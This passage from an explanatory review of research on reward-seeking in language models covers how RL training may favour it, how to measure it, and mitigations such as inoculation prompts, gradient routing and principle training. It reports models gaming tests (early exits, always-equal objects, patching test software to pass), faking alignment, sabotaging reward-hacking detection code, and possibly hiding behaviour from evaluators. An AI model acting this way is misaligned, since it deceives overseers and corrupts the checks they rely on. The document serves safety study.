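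*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, also distinguishes reward-seeking from cheating. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns reward.

All the evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the finetuning may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents and training right.

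### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking did grow during o3's training, we would like to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

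A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain how a trait spreads. Let $z$ be 1 if an attempt at a task shows the trait and 0 otherwise. Let $w$ be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that attempt, scaled so that its average is 1. The share of attempts with the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z).$$

Suppose 20% of attempts involve thinking about the grader. Training multiplies the probability of each of these attempts by 1.2 and of each other attempt by 0.95. The covariance between thinking about the grader and the multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.2 - 0.2 = 0.04$, so the share of attempts that involve it rises by that amount, to 24%.

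A trait can spread during training without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a policy stored as a table of probabilities. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the experimenters made a second trait correlate with quality. The second trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. Thinking about graders could spread in the same way, for example if a model checks its work most carefully in the attempts where it also considers how someone else will check it.

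The paper also notes that a trait cannot spread or decline if no action displays it, since the covariance is zero when $z$ is always 0. This is Turner's point in another form. However, a neural network uses the same parameters for many actions, unlike a table with a separate entry for each, so reinforcing one behaviour can make a related behaviour more likely even if the model has never tried it. For example, Denison and colleagues' models went on from gaming to editing their reward function.

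An example shows why variety matters. Suppose a model makes 100,000 successful attempts. In 100 of them it reasons about what the grader rewards, and in the rest it relies on habits that work only in the environment where it learned them.

| Number of environments | Reinforcements for each local habit | Reinforcements for reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 100 |
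| 10,000 | about 10 | 100 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. Each local habit gets only a share of it, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced in every environment. Reasoning about the grader overtakes the habits once the number of environments exceeds the inverse of its starting frequency, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found a similar trade-off. Even a very rare tendency to reason about reward could dominate by the end of training if the environments were varied enough. With the tendency's starting frequency and the variety of environments both on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was roughly a straight line.

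A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that this works only if what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others. The commenter adds that reward-seeking may have another advantage, since a model that thinks explicitly about reward may find better strategies faster, even if its first attempts are poor.

The argument explains why training favours a general strategy over a collection of local habits, but reward-seeking and "do what the user asked" are both general strategies. If every grader rewarded exactly what the user wanted, both would earn the same reward and neither would have an advantage. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders reward something else. Varied training is therefore not dangerous in itself, but a developer who adds thousands of environments will probably add some with faulty graders, which favour reward-seeking.

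The goal that training produces also depends on the model's starting point. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a small model of learning to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the behaviours a model already tends towards occur more often and so get more chances to earn reward. In the count above, if a model began by reasoning about users' wishes in half its attempts and about graders in one in a thousand, training would reinforce the reasoning about users' wishes far more. Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seeking* for a family of goals, including reward-seeking, that training could favour for similar reasons. Another goal in this family is to do whatever makes developers keep and deploy the model.

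### What models learn beyond the cheat

Training a model on tasks it can cheat on may change its behaviour far outside those tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either with synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training.

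The model learned to use the cheats. One was to end the program early with a signal that meant success. Another was to return an object that counted as equal to anything a test compared it with. A third was to change the testing software so that it reported every test as passed, which is reward-function tampering.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that no coding task had rewarded. When it was asked simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims about half the time. When researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It cooperated with malicious people in fictional scenarios.

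Standard safety training, which used conversations like those in ordinary chat, helped only in part. The model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. This is consistent with the earlier point about rewards that cover only some situations, since rewards from conversations alone fit both "behave well" and "behave well in conversation".

Changing one line of the prompt had a much larger effect. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, or even helpful because it would reveal flaws in the environments. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The same actions earned the same rewards, so something other than the rewards must have caused the drop.

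MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad behaviour. A model that cheats against its instructions becomes more like the dishonest characters in that text, whereas one that cheats with permission does not. Reward-seeking could also explain the difference, because only forbidden cheating teaches the model that reward conflicts with its developers' wishes. However, sabotaging safety research earned no reward in training, so reward-seeking alone doesn't explain the sabotage very well.

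The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers told the model about the cheats in advance. But the environments were real, and the model that edited tests in Højmark and colleagues' study also changed more broadly. Both results suggest that designers cannot treat a learned cheat as a fault confined to one task.

### Changing what models learn from cheating

Developers can respond to cheating by punishing it, permitting it, isolating what the model learns from it, or teaching the model reasons to behave well. The rewards still fit several goals whichever response developers choose, but each response can make some goals more likely than others.

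Punishing cheating is the most direct approach. It works if it stops the model from learning to cheat, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. But, as Byrnes describes, the model may learn only to avoid getting caught. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier evidence that safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Punishment may have taught such a model when good behaviour is rewarded, without changing its goals.

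Permission prompts, also called *inoculation prompts*, change what counts as the intended behaviour. Normally, every rewarded cheat is evidence that rewards don't measure what the instructions ask for, which favours the goal "get a high reward". If the prompt permits cheating, the rewards fit "do what the instructions allow" equally well, so the model's prior tendencies decide which goal it learns. The model has also practised cheating thoroughly, and Højmark and colleagues note that such a model can still generalise badly.

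GRAFT, a *gradient routing* method from October 2026, confines what a model learns from detected cheats to an extra set of parameters that developers remove after training. When a detector flags an attempt as a cheat, the algorithm updates only this extra set. On other attempts, it can update the parameters that developers intend to keep. Ideally, removing the extra set also removes the tendency to cheat.

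Unlike punishment, this gives the model no direct incentive to hide its cheating, because a flagged cheat earns as much reward as an unflagged one. Detection is still the weak point, since what the model learns from a missed cheat may be stored in the parameters that developers keep. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to avoid the need for labelled examples of cheating by starting the removable parameters with a bias towards cheating, so that they would absorb most of what the model learned from it. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, whereas earlier methods that used labels suppressed nearly all of it. According to the post's title, the approach doesn't yet work in realistic settings.

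Teaching a model principles is meant to shape the dispositions from which it generalises. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When the model then faced fictional dilemmas itself in a test, it almost never misbehaved, although it had practised giving advice rather than acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

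Training directly on situations like those in the test was less useful because it improved the model's score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. We would expect this if the model had learned which answers suit that kind of test. Advice to other people is less like the test, so good results with advice are harder to explain as a habit specific to the test.

OpenAI reports a similar effect from reinforcement learning. It mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a broader training run. The resulting model did better on more than 80% of over 50 tests, including tests of reward hacking and deception, than a model trained with the same amount of computing power. The improvement extended to subjects and kinds of grading absent from the training data. This is encouraging, but a model that had learned what graders of good behaviour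 look for might also improve on many such tests.

| Method | What it changes | Two goals that the rewards still fit equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Punish detected cheats | cheating no longer pays when seen | never cheat; never get caught |
| Permit cheating in the prompt | cheating no longer breaks the instructions | do what the instructions allow; get a high reward |
| Confine lessons from cheats | developers can remove much of what cheating taught | any two goals that differ only on tampering the model never tried |
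| Teach principles | the dispositions the model generalises from | act on the principles; please whoever grades for them |

In Bayesian terms, rewarding cheats makes the reward record favour a tampering goal over an honest one. Permitting or punishing the cheats can bring the likelihood ratio back to 1, so that the record fits both goals equally well. Teaching principles acts more like a change in the prior odds, and confining lessons discards part of what the model would have learned from the record. These methods help. If they raise the odds of an honest goal from even to 100 to 1, most training runs will produce one, but developers still can't tell from the reward record of a particular run whether it is an exception.

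### Evidence other than rewards

When two goals fit the rewards equally well, other kinds of observation can distinguish them if the goals would lead to different results. The promise-breaking test does this by creating a clearer conflict between the grader and the developer than arose in training.

A few trials of such a test can provide strong evidence. Suppose a reward-seeker would side with the grader in 80% of trials and an honest model in 20%. If a model sides with the grader in eight trials out of ten, the result multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by $4^8/4^2$, or about 4,000. But every trial shares the same possible flaws. If there is a 5% chance that the documents would push even an honest model towards the grader, no number of trials can multiply the odds by more than about 20. Checking the method on models with known goals is therefore more useful than running it again on the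 same model.

Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method will work on future models, which might detect an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it. Some current models failed to recall the implanted beliefs while working in complex environments.

Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it does or writes. Højmark and colleagues review two examples from Anthropic. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and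 it earned less reward. This showed that the representation contributed to how the model earned reward, which a probe alone could not have established.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for cheating that the model's written reasoning does not reveal. They use gradients, the changes that training on an answer would make to the network.

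Finding that a model represents its grader does not show which goal the model has, since an honest programmer also thinks about the tests. It would be more informative to change that representation when honesty and reward conflict, and see which of the two the model then pursues.

If a model fails a test and developers train it until it passes, the test becomes another source of reward, and a model that has learned only to pass the test fits the record of rewards as well as an honest one. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to decide whether to keep a model, but choosing among many models this way also gradually favours those that pass for the wrong reasons.
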